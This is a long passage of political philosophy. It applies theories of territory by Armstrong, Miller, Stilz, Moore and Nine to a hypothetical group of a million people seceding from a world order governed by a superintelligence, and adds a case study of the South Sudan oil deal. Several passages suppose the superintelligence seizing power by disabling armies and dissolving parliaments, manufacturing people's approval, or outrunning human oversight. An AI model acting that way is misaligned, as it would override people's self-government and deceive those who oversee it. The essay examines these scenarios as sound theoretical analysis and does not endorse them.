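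Angell, in *Chris Armstrong on Global Equality and Special Claims to Resources*, rejects this requirement. Angell imagines Zelda, who spends most of her time in a virtual world that costs her $20 a year. She doesn't care where the money comes from, but she needs it for the life she has chosen as much as a swimmer needs a favourite childhood lake. If the point is to respect people's choices about how to live, it seems arbitrary to count the lake and ignore the subscription. This is a good argument for giving the million some compute, though not for giving them any particular data centre. A million people like Zelda would need $20 million a year, a negligible sum for a superintelligence's economy.

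But claims of this kind grow with people's ambitions. Angell says that the more resources a state's practices require, the more extensive its claims. A group that wanted to simulate entire planets would have a far larger claim than one that wanted to farm, and the remaining order could have even larger plans. Angell allows that the claims of others may override such demands, so the limit has to come from a principle of fair distribution, which attachment doesn't provide.

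Attachment supports a slightly stronger claim to distant stars than to chips. Each star is a particular thing, and people have steered by the Pole Star and told stories about the Pleiades for thousands of years, so they can have a symbolic attachment to a star. Armstrong points out that someone whose life includes walking in the woods needs access to the woods, but doesn't need to own them or keep other walkers out. Similarly, someone attached to the Pleiades needs them to keep shining. That might justify a veto on dismantling them, which many peoples would share, but it could not justify a right to their energy. Almost all stars are too faint to see without a telescope, and nobody is attached to those.

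### What comes with the valley

If the valley's people gained jurisdiction over all 30,000 km², Armstrong would still require them to argue separately for its resources, partly because the people who improve a nation's resources are often outsiders, as when Chinese companies develop minerals in Africa. Nobody has improved some other resources, such as undiscovered ore. And where a nation has made a resource more valuable, it has a claim only to the added value, which would justify a share of the income but not full control.

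The natural reply is Miller's argument from security, that a share of the income is not safe if somebody else can rewrite the rules. Armstrong applies the same argument to outsiders. If they helped to create the value, their share would be just as unsafe under the nation's exclusive control. He suggests that everyone with a stake should share in the jurisdiction. That seems right for the factories, since the valley's people created at most a small part of their value.

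Armstrong argues that the strongest claims from attachment involve small communities and particular resources. His example is the Saami, roughly sixty thousand people who have herded reindeer across northern Scandinavia for over a thousand years. Their herds cross national borders, so their claim counts against exclusive national control. He finds no nation whose members mostly identify with it because of a direct relationship with some resource. *Attachment, Sustainability, and Control over Natural Resources* argues that fewer attachments count than he supposes, but that the strongest can justify more control than he allows. The group's attachment to the burial hill might be that strong. If there were copper under the hill, the group could reasonably refuse to let anyone mine it, and a world that produces 1,000 units could get its copper elsewhere.

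Miller says in a note that a nationalist theory would not be flawed if it justified only a limited set of resource rights. The 10 units that the machines produce would then be a separate matter. The group's own contribution to them is tiny, since even if the terraces still existed and were as productive as ever, they would account for about one part in a hundred thousand.

Jurisdiction could bring in much more than that, because it normally includes the power to tax. A tax of 10% on the factories would raise 1 unit a year, as much as the whole world produced before the superintelligence. The order would therefore have reason to move the factories, or exempt them from local tax, before recognising the new border.

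Simmons's equal share would cut the group's land to 14,900 km², but for Miller the size of a homeland depends on its history, and he has no rule that reduces it to match the group's population. Even an egalitarian might let the group keep the whole valley. Armstrong thinks people may hold more than an equal share of natural resources if they have less of other things, and a group that left without the factories would be far poorer than the people it left behind. But if the group kept its tax of 1 unit, it would have ten times the world's average output per head, and Armstrong's principle would count against letting it keep twice its equal share of the land.

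## Claims from occupancy and legitimate government: Stilz

For the political philosopher Anna Stilz, a group's claim to territory depends on whether people have built their lives in a place without wronging anyone, and whether the government there treats them justly and has their support. The group doesn't need an ancient homeland or a chain of title going back to the first farmer. Her view helps people whose families have lived for two or three generations in a district that the order laid out, and who would probably fail Miller's test of a special and separable tie. It could also help the order, because a superintelligence that governs justly and with wide support might have a claim to the district by the same criteria.

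### Four conditions for holding territory

Stilz builds on Kant, whose case for the state begins with the freedom to use things. People can't carry out their purposes unless they may take things for themselves. But a woman who fences a field on her own authority takes it from everyone else who might have used it. Her neighbours are as free as she is, so her decision alone can't bind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's solution is a common authority whose law settles who owns what. Unlike Locke, who has landowners join a state by consent, Kant holds that people in this position must join one whether or not they consent.

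Kant's argument leaves open which state they must join. Stilz, who had written about political membership and obligation in *Liberal Loyalty* (2009), addressed this question in *Nations, states, and territory* (2011). She argues that a state has rights over a territory if it meets four conditions. It must effectively run a system of law that regulates property there. Its subjects must have a legitimate claim to occupy the land. It must rule "in the name of the people", which means protecting their basic rights and giving them a part in politics. And it must not be a usurper.

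The occupancy condition ties a state to a particular place. A superintelligence would hold the district only through the people who live there. If it covered an empty desert with automated factories, it would have trouble claiming the desert as territory on this account, however well it ran the factories.

### How the 2019 book changes the theory

*Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) bases its theory on three values: occupancy, basic justice and collective self-determination. Occupancy is a right to live permanently in an area and to use it for social, cultural and economic practices. Others may not remove the occupants or interfere in ways that undermine those practices. Stilz explains in Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013) that occupancy is neither property nor jurisdiction, because even a child or a homeless person has a right to keep living in the area.

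Stilz bases occupancy rights on located life plans, the projects and relationships that structure a person's life and depend on where that person lives. Office workers need offices and internet access, churchgoers need their church, and nearly everyone needs to be near friends and family. Some plans depend on a single place, as the Taos Pueblo's worship at Blue Lake does.

Basic justice is the Kantian part of the theory. A state must have working courts and laws that secure people's safety, subsistence and personal freedom. It must also represent its people's shared political will. Stilz tells Morales-Gálvez (2021) in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* that citizens can share such a will and still disagree about most policies, provided they want to live together under common institutions. People who accept the institutions that coerce them don't have to face the state as an alien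 power. A "people" in this sense must be willing to cooperate politically but doesn't need a common culture. The three values don't include a separate ban on usurpers, but self-determination excludes much of what such a ban would, since few peoples willingly accept a usurper.

### Whether a superintelligence could qualify

A superintelligence could easily run an effective legal system, and it could also keep people safe and fed and allow free speech. The residents meet the occupancy condition if they displaced nobody. Whether the superintelligence is a usurper depends on how it came to power. It would be one if it had disabled the world's armies and dissolved the parliaments, but probably not if the parliaments had voted to hand over the work of governing while they could still refuse.

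Participation is harder to provide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies six requirements of good government to a superintelligence with a limited mandate and finds that it fails four. Better institutions could probably fix two of the failures, by keeping the mandate limited and making the arrangement hold up under stress. The other two are that citizens can't follow the reasoning behind decisions and can't control a ruler that will always be far more capable than they are. Rost thinks these require new political theory. Checks that normally back each other up also start to fail together because they all depend on the same ability to oversee the ruler; for example, an assembly that can't understand the budget is unlikely to notice when it should switch the system off.

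An elected assembly that votes on the superintelligence's proposals would formally meet the 2011 condition. But if its members can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, their votes don't amount to informed consent.

Stilz might be less troubled than Rost by people's lack of control over a superintelligence. Rost takes the requirement of control from Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free under a government only if they share control over it. Stilz doubts that democratic control is enough, because a permanent minority can have its votes counted fairly and still live under other people's convictions. For her, a government must reflect its people's shared judgments about how they should be governed, and by whom. People could presumably judge that they should be governed by something they can't fully understand, much as patients accept surgeons. They could partly assess its record, since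 they can see whether the courts are quick and the water is clean, but not what else the superintelligence might have done with the same resources.

The greater difficulty is that a superintelligence that wanted people's approval could probably produce it, and then a survey showing 95% approval would be poor evidence of what they would have decided on their own. But an order that people knowingly chose, and could still reject, has a fair claim to be legitimate. If the superintelligence writes all the laws and nobody has any say, the order fails the 2011 test no matter how good the laws are.

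### Leaving a legitimate order

Even in a legitimate state, Stilz gives a minority a claim to govern itself if it has been unable to affirm the state for a significant period, already has its own representative practices in some territory, and could build minimally just institutions on them. She usually prefers autonomy within the larger state, especially where only a bare majority in the territory wants independence. But she thinks there is often a right to secede where nearly everyone in the territory wants to, war is not a real prospect, and both states would be viable. The larger state then has to negotiate a separation. The million, who all want to leave, fit this description well.

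The family of four could veto the secession under Simmons's footnote, but not under Stilz's theory. Stilz doesn't let a handful of people opt out of a territorial government, because they owe it to their neighbours to live under the same settled law, and a state can't define property or control pollution house by house. For the same reasons, the million believers scattered across the world would get no land. De Schutter (2021), reviewing *Territorial Sovereignty*, notes that Stilz would let dispersed minorities run some things for themselves, such as education.

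The existing state may refuse a secession that would probably lead to catastrophe, such as civil war or grave violations of rights. The group keeps its claim, and the state may have to honour it once things are more stable. The remaining order might say that an unsupervised district could build a dangerous AI. That could be a good reason to wait, but the superintelligence would be judging the danger while being a party to the dispute.

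Beyond their homes and livelihoods, the million would gain jurisdiction over the district, including its courts, planning and taxes, but not full control of its borders. In an example De Schutter quotes, Stilz says that if Alaska left the United States, it would still have to let in Americans who have family or work there. A right to secede also doesn't settle who gets the factories. The two sides would have to negotiate, and Stilz's three values give little guidance on how to divide the factories.

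The group's control over natural resources would also have limits. Heyward (2020), in *Territory, self-determination, and climate change*, describes Stilz's plan for forests that absorb carbon. Countries would manage them jointly, and those that kept their forests standing would be compensated for the cost of protecting them and the development they gave up. If the order asked the million to leave their forest alone, the payment would depend on whether the development given up was the farms they might have built, producing a hundred-thousandth of a unit a year, or the factories the superintelligence might have built there, producing 5 units a year. The farms seem the right baseline, because the million couldn't have built the factories. Heyward questions whether such payments are compensation, since people aren't normally entitled to money for refraining from harming others. She suggests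 that a duty to relieve poverty may explain them better, in which case the million would get nothing unless they were poor.

### Leaving an illegitimate one

Suppose instead that the superintelligence seized power and writes the laws alone. The order then has no right to govern the district, but the residents keep their occupancy rights, which don't depend on any government. De Schutter reads these rights as including a right to establish a state that controls the area.

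On Stilz's account, however, territorial rights belong to a state that does justice and represents its people, so the million residents get them only by setting up courts and a government that they accept, which they are obliged to do. Until then, no outsider may take over the district, since a new ruler would have no more support there than the old one.

The order's failure doesn't give the million a larger share of anything outside the district, because the other 9.999 billion people have suffered the same wrong and occupy their own districts. It also doesn't make the million the owners of the local factories, because an order can lose the right to govern a place without everything in it passing to the residents.

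The outcome is different if the order drove the million's grandparents out of the district and settled them elsewhere. Stilz thinks that people expelled by a state nearly always have a right to return, and that most of the settlers who replaced them have to leave. But children don't inherit occupancy rights the way they might inherit a farm. A descendant of the Huguenots, the Protestants whom Louis XIV drove out of France, has no right to move back if nothing in her life depends on living there. Grandchildren who are flourishing elsewhere may have a claim to compensation, but not to return. So if a superintelligence made everyone it moved comfortable, most claims to return would probably lapse within two generations.

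If the grandchildren aren't flourishing, those responsible for the expulsion owe them a good place to live. Stilz says this place could be somewhere other than the old home, with some political autonomy. This is one of the few cases in her theory where a group could be owed land it doesn't already live on.

### A place to live and what the place is worth

Suppose a family in the district has a field that would once have rented for $500 a year. The superintelligence now wants the site for a factory, and the rent would be $500,000. The family still grow vegetables there and walk across it to see their neighbours. Their life plans haven't changed, so they have the same right to stay as before, and they would also have it if the rent had fallen to nothing.

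Occupancy protects people's interest in continuing their lives. If the land's rent rises a thousandfold, that interest does not grow as much. Stilz says an occupancy right need not include income from the land or rights over its natural resources. A full property right usually includes both, so a property-based theory like Simmons's must at least specify who gets the increase in rent.

The family might still make some money by holding out, since the order can't simply remove them and may offer them a large sum to go. But it would pay no more than it saves by building here rather than at the next best site, and a superintelligence that can build almost anywhere might save very little. The family's right to refuse lets them bargain, but it doesn't show that anyone owes them a share of the factory's output.

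Heyward argues that the theory should include more than a right to stay, because people can lose a place without moving. Inuit hunters still live in the Arctic, but the ice is thinning and the animals they hunt are changing their routes. She calls this non-spatial removal and thinks people have a right against it. A superintelligence could easily cause it, say by diverting the river or filling a quiet valley with cargo aircraft. Such a right would let the million insist on changes to how the factories operate, even if they had no claim to the profits.

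The same right might apply to closing the factories. If people have built their lives around cheap power and automatic clinics, an order that shut them all down on independence day would also destroy the place they knew. That seems a good reason for a long transition but a weaker one for permanent supply, because Heyward is concerned with swift or severe changes, and people can revise their plans if they have time.

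### Moore and the rights of groups

Margaret Moore agrees with Stilz about much of this, but gives part of the right to groups. On her view, individuals have a right of residency, which protects them against removal, while a group has a right of occupancy over the area where its members carry on their collective projects. Territorial rights come from the group's right. According to Meisels's review of *A Political Theory of Territory*, a group is a people in Moore's sense if its members think of themselves as a group, want to set up political institutions and are able to, and have a history of political cooperation.

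Because the people, rather than the state, hold the right, the million could have territorial rights before they had their own government. Moore uses this point against theories that start from states, including Stilz's as it then stood, because under those theories no one can identify who holds the right until a state exists. In an illegitimate order, the million could therefore claim that the district had been theirs all along, not merely that they were free to found a state there.

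A people with this right can also decide what kind of place it wants to live in. If the order wanted to double the number of factories, the group could refuse because its members want a farming valley. Stilz gives individuals less power than this, since each person's plans might survive one more factory. But the power to decide what happens in the valley doesn't entitle the group to everything produced there. Moore allows peoples only limited rights over their resources, because natural resources are unfairly distributed and everyone has a right to subsistence.

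Moore treats disputes over places that nobody occupies, such as the seabed and the deep underground, as disputes about property rather than territory. Asteroids seem to belong with them. Nobody lives on an asteroid yet, so neither the group nor the order could claim one as an occupant, though people who lived on one for a generation might.

Both theories require a group to be capable of running institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many groups lack this ability because others unjustly denied it to them. A superintelligence that had abolished every local council could cite the million's lack of experience as a reason to keep them in the order. Moore answers that outsiders have duties to assist such groups as well as not to interfere with them. The encyclopedia entry calls this answer open to the charge of being ad hoc, but it has some appeal here. The order could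 train judges and lend the new state an administration with very little effort, and the group could include this help in what it asks for on leaving.

### Whether a juster ruler may take over

Functionalists believe that a state's territorial rights depend only on how well it does its job. Like Catala, Stilz objects that this would let a just state extend its borders, at least when it could do so without violating anyone's rights. On the functionalist view, the superintelligence could then take the district back the day after the million left. In *Territorial Jurisdiction*, Taylor calls such a case an ideal takeover, in which one state takes another's land without violence and then governs it justly.

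Taylor is a functionalist, and notes that functionalism has several versions. If territory belongs to whichever state would be most just, the superintelligence gets the whole Earth. If every state above some threshold of justice keeps its territory, even against a more just rival, the million's state is secure once it reaches the threshold. But any threshold seems either to give states just below it too little protection or to protect some that commit serious injustices. Taylor prefers a sliding scale modelled on self-defence, where a state becomes liable to more interference as its injustices get worse. A fairly minor injustice might then justify economic sanctions but not occupation. This would protect a small new state against annexation, though perhaps not against constant interference, because a superintelligence would notice every fault and could find a proportionate response to each.

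Stilz replies that people have a claim against alien rule. In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), she argues that legitimate states sometimes have a right against interference even when their decisions fall short of social justice, because outsiders should respect a people's way of deciding for itself. Wellman's *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) rejects the analogy between states and individuals. He thinks individuals may claim non-interference when they behave badly, but not when they violate someone else's rights. If the million adopted a tax system that treated the poor unfairly, Stilz could object to the superintelligence interfering, while Wellman's answer would depend on whether the system violated anyone's rights.

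Even Stilz limits this protection. De Schutter quotes her as saying that self-determination "is not the only value", and that an urgent need for justice, security or public order can outweigh the wrong of ruling people against their will. If the new state collapsed into violence and no milder remedy worked, the superintelligence could step in. De Schutter adds that Stilz's case against a world state depends on what people happen to want. There is currently no global people willing to live under one government, but if one came into being, her objection would disappear. So instead of annexing the district, the superintelligence could be a generous neighbour for fifty years and wait for the million's grandchildren to ask to come back. Stilz would not object if the decision was really their own.

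### Where the border would run

Stilz locates a people's "core" territory where the life plans of those who cooperate politically form dense, overlapping networks. This works for a town, but De Schutter points out that people with relatives overseas or holy places abroad have plans that fit no state's borders. Many of the million probably have friends and work all over the world, because they grew up in a single worldwide order. Stilz could protect those ties by requiring open access, as in the Alaskan example, but De Schutter can't see why occupancy would then be a reason for having separate states at all. Stilz tells Morales-Gálvez that occupancy alone doesn't favour the sovereign state over other arrangements. It shows roughly where a state's territory should lie, and self-determination is the reason to have a state there.

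Moore's account has a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says she concedes that group occupancy identifies only heartlands, so a further principle, such as consent or convention, has to settle the exact boundary. Groups that occupy the same land may have to share power.

Suppose again that the million people's homes, farms, roads and parks take up 6,000 km², which is their core. A working government needs a continuous area, so they could reasonably add the land between the towns and the hills that supply their water, perhaps another 4,000 km². That would give them 10,000 km², about two thirds of an equal share. Their case for the other 20,000 km² of forest and rock is weak, but the order's isn't obviously better, since nobody who stays under its government lives there either. Moore would treat the claim to that land as a question of property. If the residents were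 ranchers who used all 30,000 km², Stilz's core would cover the whole district, and she has no rule like Simmons's that would cut it to the equal share of 14,900 km². But she wouldn't let the ranchers turn away people who had nowhere else to build a life, unless the newcomers would do them significant harm.

The machines in the district still make 10 units a year. Suppose the group's million people use 0.02 units of that to run their homes, farms and clinics, which is two hundred times what a million people lived on before the superintelligence. Occupancy gives the group a decent argument for keeping that supply going while they build their own. The argument doesn't extend to the other 9.98 units, because nobody's life in the district depends on them.

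## Claims from governing land well: Nine

Stilz denies that governing a place well is enough to gain a right to it. The philosopher Cara Nine comes closer to saying that it is, because she treats good government as work that makes land more valuable. In *Global Justice and Territory*, Nine (2012) gives territorial rights to groups that establish minimal conditions of justice in a region. This could support the million's claim to the 20,000 km² of forest and rock where nobody lives, since a court's authority can cover a forest as easily as a town. It could also support the order's claim, since the order has governed the entire Earth.

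### Law as an improvement

According to Nine, a state improves its territory by making and enforcing rules about such things as property and contracts, much as Locke's farmer improves a field by ploughing it. A warehouse in a port where anyone can seize the cargo is worth very little. If the port acquires honest courts, the warehouse becomes valuable, even if the building hasn't changed. No single merchant produced the increase, so Nine credits it to the group whose institutions did.

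Simmons builds a territory out of the holdings of individuals who have consented to join a state. Nine rejects this approach in *A Lockean Theory of Territory* (2008). According to Barbieri's doctoral thesis on territorial rights, her reason is that holding territory includes the power to set the rules of property, and owners can't create that power by pooling their property because what they own depends on how somebody uses that power. *May Lockean Doughnuts Have Holes?* (2008), a reply to Nine, defends the individual version against her objections. A Lockean could say, for instance, that a farmer knows roughly what is his before there is a state, and joins one partly to settle the boundary.

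The disagreement matters to the million because Nine's theory doesn't rest on consent. If a family refused to join the new state, its land would still be part of that state's territory, and a farmer could not remove a farm from the old state's territory just by owning it.

On Barbieri's account, a group can hold territory only if its members share a conception of justice, it lasts across generations, and it is at least potentially able to meet minimal standards of justice. For Nine, those standards include protecting the human rights of members and outsiders and not attacking other groups. The group's relationship to the land must also satisfy principles of desert, efficiency and autonomy. Desert requires that the group's own labour produced the added value. Efficiency requires that its institutions make the most efficient use of the land. Autonomy requires that control of the territory lets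 people govern themselves, which they need for a sense of belonging and respect.

A group that passes gets more than Armstrong would allow, because Nine defends exclusive rights to natural resources even where they keep the world unequal. *Natural Resources, Collective Self-Determination, and Secession* (Dietrich, 2018) explains that Nine thinks a group acquires these rights by using resources in a way that creates value, by which she means political justice. If the million paid for their courts with the copper under their district, they might therefore have a claim to the copper itself, not only to the power to regulate it.

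Locke's two limits, against taking too much and against waste, still apply, but to groups instead of individuals. Nine has applied this framework to island states that rising seas may submerge. A people that loses its whole territory no longer has enough land, so other states might have to make room for it. That would be a useful precedent for a group whose valley the order had flooded for a reservoir, but less useful for the million believers scattered across the world, who never had a territory to lose.

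### Who holds what a superintelligence governs

Suppose the superintelligence's courts settle every case within a day and corruption has almost vanished. By Nine's measure, this enormously improves all the land on Earth. The territory might then belong to the superintelligence, to all ten billion people it governs, or to whoever authorised it to govern them.

The superintelligence would do well on the principles of desert and efficiency. But Nine gives territory to peoples, and a superintelligence has no members who share a conception of justice and pass it on to their children. The principle of autonomy also protects human needs, such as belonging, that a superintelligence may not have.

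The ten billion have a better case. Laws work largely because people obey them, report crimes and give evidence, so the people do some of the work of governing even if a machine writes every law. A superintelligence might need less of this help than a human state does, since it could watch every street itself. If the ten billion are a single people, the million have no territory of their own and hold only a ten-thousandth of the say over the territory everyone shares.

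The million would have to show that they are a separate people. Barbieri objects that Nine, at least in her earlier theory, doesn't explain how to tell one group from another. A shared conception of justice is the obvious test. The million believe that human beings should make their own laws, while most of the others are content to let the superintelligence make them. This is a disagreement about justice, but neighbours in any city could have the same one.

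The claim of whoever authorised the superintelligence seems the strongest. A town that hires an engineer to drain its marsh keeps the drained marsh. Likewise, people who appointed a superintelligence to govern them, and can still dismiss it, have some reason to count its government as their own work. What the million can take then depends on who made the appointment:

- If the district had its own parliament, which joined the order by treaty, its people improved their territory through an agent and can keep the territory when they dismiss the agent.
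- If one world assembly made the appointment, the improvement belongs to the whole world, and the million were only part of it.
- If the superintelligence seized power, nobody can claim its work in this way, and it is unclear who holds the territory.

Even the district with its own parliament has a weakness in its case, because signing a treaty contributes little to a century of government. A successful claim would also give it only territorial rights, since who owns what the machines produce is a separate question.

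### The group that never had its turn

Margaret Moore, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on territory, objects that Nine's 2012 theory is "purely retrospective" because it entitles a state to a place for what the state has done there. But the state has kept everyone else out, so it can't show that it has done more than another government would have. The theory also can't decide between two groups that each hope to found a state in the same region, because neither has governed it yet.

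The objection is especially serious for the million. If the order has run the district's courts for a century, they can hardly have improved the land by governing it themselves. Nine requires only a *potential* capacity for justice, which helps the million count as the right kind of group but doesn't make up for the governing they haven't done.

One could try to repair the theory by comparing the order's results with what the million would have achieved in charge. Measured by output, the million would do far worse, because the machines in their district make a hundred thousand times what a million people once produced. Any other group would fall short of the order by a similar margin.

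The million do much better if the comparison is about justice, the value that matters most to Nine. They could probably have run decent courts, since Estonia does so with a population not much larger. If the standard is minimal, settling a case in a day instead of a year earns no extra credit, so both governments would pass. The theory would then need another way to choose between them. It could use the principle of efficiency, but that favours the order.

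It may be more useful to look at what the million have governed themselves. If they ran the schools, the water board and the forest patrols under the order's general law, some of the improvement is theirs. A group that hoped to leave in twenty years would therefore be wise to take on as many local duties as it could. An order that wanted to keep the district could weaken the group's claim by offering to do everything for it.

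### Rivers and cities

Nine's 2022 book *Sharing Territories* starts from a different picture, that of people along a river who rely on the same water whichever group they belong to. She and the philosopher Paulina Ochoa Espejo offer this as an alternative to what they call the "desert island" model, which imagines each people alone on its own land. Barbieri explains that, on this view, a right to occupy a place brings access to the basic resources there, but no exclusive right to exploit them.

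In *Sharing Territories*, Nine argues that people in closely connected places, which she calls *foundational territories*, can't respect one another's rights without common institutions, so they have a duty to create them. Luoma (2023), reviewing the book, gives the example of a country that builds a dam to make electricity, causing farmers in the next country downstream to lose water and nutrients. Foundational territories include cities as well as river basins, and some cross existing borders, as the Great Lakes do. She holds that states must not divide them. Their institutions have first authority over matters that need local coordination, and they negotiate their other powers with larger units.

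In the example, four million people might live in the basin of the district's river, including the million. Under the 2022 theory, the new border couldn't split authority over the basin. All four million would go on managing the water together, while the million could presumably run their own schools and courts. Luoma explains that Nine judges a group's autonomy by how well it performs particular political functions, and that depending on others sometimes helps it perform them. Nine therefore needn't regard the shared management as a failure of self-determination. The million would also no longer have to show that they had improved the land.

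Moore makes three objections to Nine's theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks Nine exaggerates how much her theory differs from Moore's and Stilz's, which also tie people to places. She doubts that either ecology or social ties can show where a place ends, because a person's relationships don't all have the same location. And she asks why people who share a resource should have to share a government. If three indigenous peoples live along one river and each wants its own institutions, they can make a treaty about the water. Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, form one dense urban area divided by a national border. Their residents can cooperate over travel and still prefer to be Americans and Canadians.

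Luoma admires the book but raises a similar doubt, asking why treaties or bilateral commissions wouldn't provide enough coordination. The United States and Canada already have the International Joint Commission for the waters they share.

These objections are strong when the neighbours have something to offer each other or a third party to complain to. A treaty with a superintelligence may be only as reliable as the superintelligence's promise to keep it, but a joint authority doesn't look much safer. Nine would send disputes about the limits of these territories to a higher level of government, which here is the superintelligence itself. Barbieri worries that, without adequate regulation above them, the more powerful groups would impose their control. For the million, the choice between a treaty and a joint authority therefore matters less than whether anyone could enforce either one.

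### Grids, chips and updates

Some of the order's systems may be as hard to divide as a river. One grid might carry electricity around the world, a few plants might make all the chips, and the superintelligence might write every software update. If any closely connected system counted as a foundational territory, the whole Earth would be one, and the rule against dividing such a territory would prohibit all secession.

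That would be an odd result for a theory of self-determination. Joint management could sensibly be limited to systems the group can't replace, though Nine doesn't propose this. People in a valley can't make a second river, but they can build a power station, so a shared grid would justify joint management only until they had enough power of their own. Afterwards the two sides could keep a connection for emergencies.

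Chips are harder to replace. The million might take every data centre in the district and still gradually lose their computing power. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, 59% would be working after five years and 35% after ten. To keep the full number running for twenty years, the group would need two full sets of spares or its own chip plant. A plant needs very pure chemicals and very precise machine tools, which a million people might be unable to make without the order's help.

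Software updates create a different problem, because whoever writes them can gain access to the machines. An order that sends monthly updates to the district's clinics and courts might be able to read their records or shut down their computers, whatever the border treaty says. But if the group refuses the updates, its machines will keep security flaws that the order is better than anyone at finding.

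The group could ask for the designs and source code so that its own engineers could make repairs. The order could copy these using almost no resources. But the engineers might not understand them, and some people would reasonably prefer slower machines that they could check.

The order might want to keep some control over compute in the district, for example to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Dietrich's work on natural resources suggests how. He argues that a people must control the resources in its territory, because it can't turn a valley into a nature reserve if an outside body may mine the coal there. Outsiders may limit this control to prevent harm, but they should choose the limit that least damages self-determination. General rules leave a people some discretion, while an outside agency that manages the territory's resources itself removes it. By the same reasoning, a cap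 on the size of AI systems trained in the district would be better than a resident inspector who approves every program.

### South Sudan's oil

South Sudan seceded from Sudan in July 2011 and took three quarters of the formerly united country's oil reserves, according to ECOS's *South Sudan to Receive Payment From Sudan for Disputed Crude* (2012). South Sudan had no coast, and the export pipelines ran through Sudan. The two governments had not agreed on what the south would pay to use them.

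Sudan took some of the oil, saying this made up for unpaid fees. South Sudan accused it of stealing crude worth $815 million and shut down its own production in January 2012. The shutdown endangered both economies, as USIP's *Sudan, South Sudan Strike Oil Deal* describes. In April, South Sudan captured the disputed town of Heglig, which produced more than half of Sudan's oil, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sudan and South Sudan strike oil exportation deal*.

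A press release from the Government of South Sudan (2012) lists what each side wanted for one of the two pipelines and what they settled on in August 2012.

| Dollars per barrel | South Sudan's offer | Agreed fee | Sudan's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 1.07 | 1.60 | 5.00 |
| Transport | 7.40 | 8.40 | 25.00 |
| Transit | 0.69 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| All three | 9.16 | 11.00 | 36.00 |

The other pipeline cost $9.10 a barrel. Sudan conceded less than these figures suggest, because the south also promised it $3.028 billion over three and a half years, about a third of the gap that the lost oil had left in Sudan's finances. The United Nations' *Letter dated 1 October 2012 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (2012), which contains the full agreement, sets the rate for this transfer at $15 a barrel. The total on the more expensive route was therefore $26 a barrel until about 202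 million barrels had gone through.

The agreement resembles Moore's treaty more than Nine's shared territory. Each state has sovereignty over the oil and facilities on its own side of the border, and the south has a right of access to Sudan's pipelines. If the south doesn't pay, Sudan may sell enough of the south's oil to cover the debt, then suspend the service, and eventually shut the system down. If Sudan breaks the agreement and interrupts the exports, the south may suspend the $15 transfer, and after sixty days it may end the agreement. The monitoring committee is a small element of shared government. Global Witness' *Public accountability absent new Sudan and South Sudan oil deal* reports that the committee has members from both sides and a chairperson appointed by the African Union.

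Dietrich would also let the remaining state keep part of the income from deposits it helped to develop. Its share would shrink as the new state made its own investments, and it would get nothing from deposits that nobody had developed before the separation. A payment that stops after three and a half years roughly fits this principle, although its size depended on Sudan's financial gap, not on what Sudan had invested. If the copper under the million's district was still undeveloped when they left, the order would have no claim to the income on this ground.

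### Terms for the million

If the district's own parliament had appointed the superintelligence, the million could be entitled to all 30,000 km² under Nine's 2012 theory, because the law they authorised covered the empty forest as well as the towns. Her limit on holdings wouldn't clearly reduce this to an equal share of 14,900 km². Barbieri takes such limits to require that everyone have enough to meet their needs, and the order would still have more than 99.9% of the world's land. If a world assembly had appointed it instead, the million would have no separate territory under the 2012 theory, but under the 2022 theory they could still claim a part in governing their river and towns.

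Neither result would protect them from the kind of dispute that stopped South Sudan's oil. South Sudan could bargain because Sudan needed the money. If the million shut down every machine in their district, the order would lose only 1% of its output. If the order cut them off, they might fall back to what a million people once lived on and lose 99.5% of their income, so the order could wait much longer than they could. It is also hard to think of a body that could appoint a chairperson whom the superintelligence would have to respect, as the African Union did in South Sudan's dispute.

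The million should therefore worry less about the fee for using the order's systems than about how long they could manage without those systems. Before independence, they could ask for enough power stations to meet their own needs, the two sets of spare chips, and the designs for everything they would have to repair. The order could easily supply these, since the goods and services the million use in a year amount to 0.002% of its output. South Sudan's government expected to have an alternative pipeline running within three and a half years. The million would be safer with spares that lasted well beyond the date they expected to open their own chip plant.

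The group can't stockpile a river, so it would still need a joint authority for the basin. If seats were allocated by population, the other three million residents could outvote the group on every dam. Equal votes for the two sides would at least let the group block a new dam.

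## Who is owed what a superintelligence made

The machines in the district make 10 units each year, and the million need only about 0.02 units for the lives they lead there. To claim much more, they have to argue that the output is at least partly theirs because of how it was made. Locke touched on this question when he listed three things that a man may take from common land and own: the grass his horse has bitten, the turf his servant has cut and the ore he has dug himself. He wrote that "the labour that was mine" made all three his property, although he did only the digging.

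A superintelligence could take the place of either the horse or the servant. The owner needs no agreement with the horse, which is property, while the servant has usually agreed to work for wages and the master gets the turf. In both cases the product goes to whoever the worker was working for, so who is owed what a superintelligence made depends on whom it serves. That might be the engineers who built it, the shareholders who paid for it, all ten billion people or, if it seized power, nobody.

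Even if no one disputed whom the superintelligence worked for, its master would still have to show that the superintelligence was entitled to use the district's ground and river. In Locke's example, a man owns the ore he digs only where he already shares a right to it. Similarly, a servant who cuts turf from a neighbour's lawn doesn't make it his master's.

David Ellerman doesn't think the master should get the turf his servant cut. *Intro to Prop Theory* (2012) argues that everyone who works in an enterprise is in fact responsible for its results, good and bad, and that employment contracts violate Locke's own principle by giving the whole product to the employer. If that is right, the credit for the 10 units belongs to the people who worked on the superintelligence and perhaps, if it can be responsible for anything, to the superintelligence. Anyone who claims the good results should also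 accept responsibility for the bad ones, so shareholders who want the output should expect to pay for the damage if a factory poisons a river.

### The shareholders' claim

People who own a tool normally own what they make with it. The shareholders of an AI company can also argue that they paid for the research when it might have failed.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, builds on this ordinary idea of ownership. He proposes leaving the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, to companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He compares this with nationalisation using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient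 of roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If the United States took over the project and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

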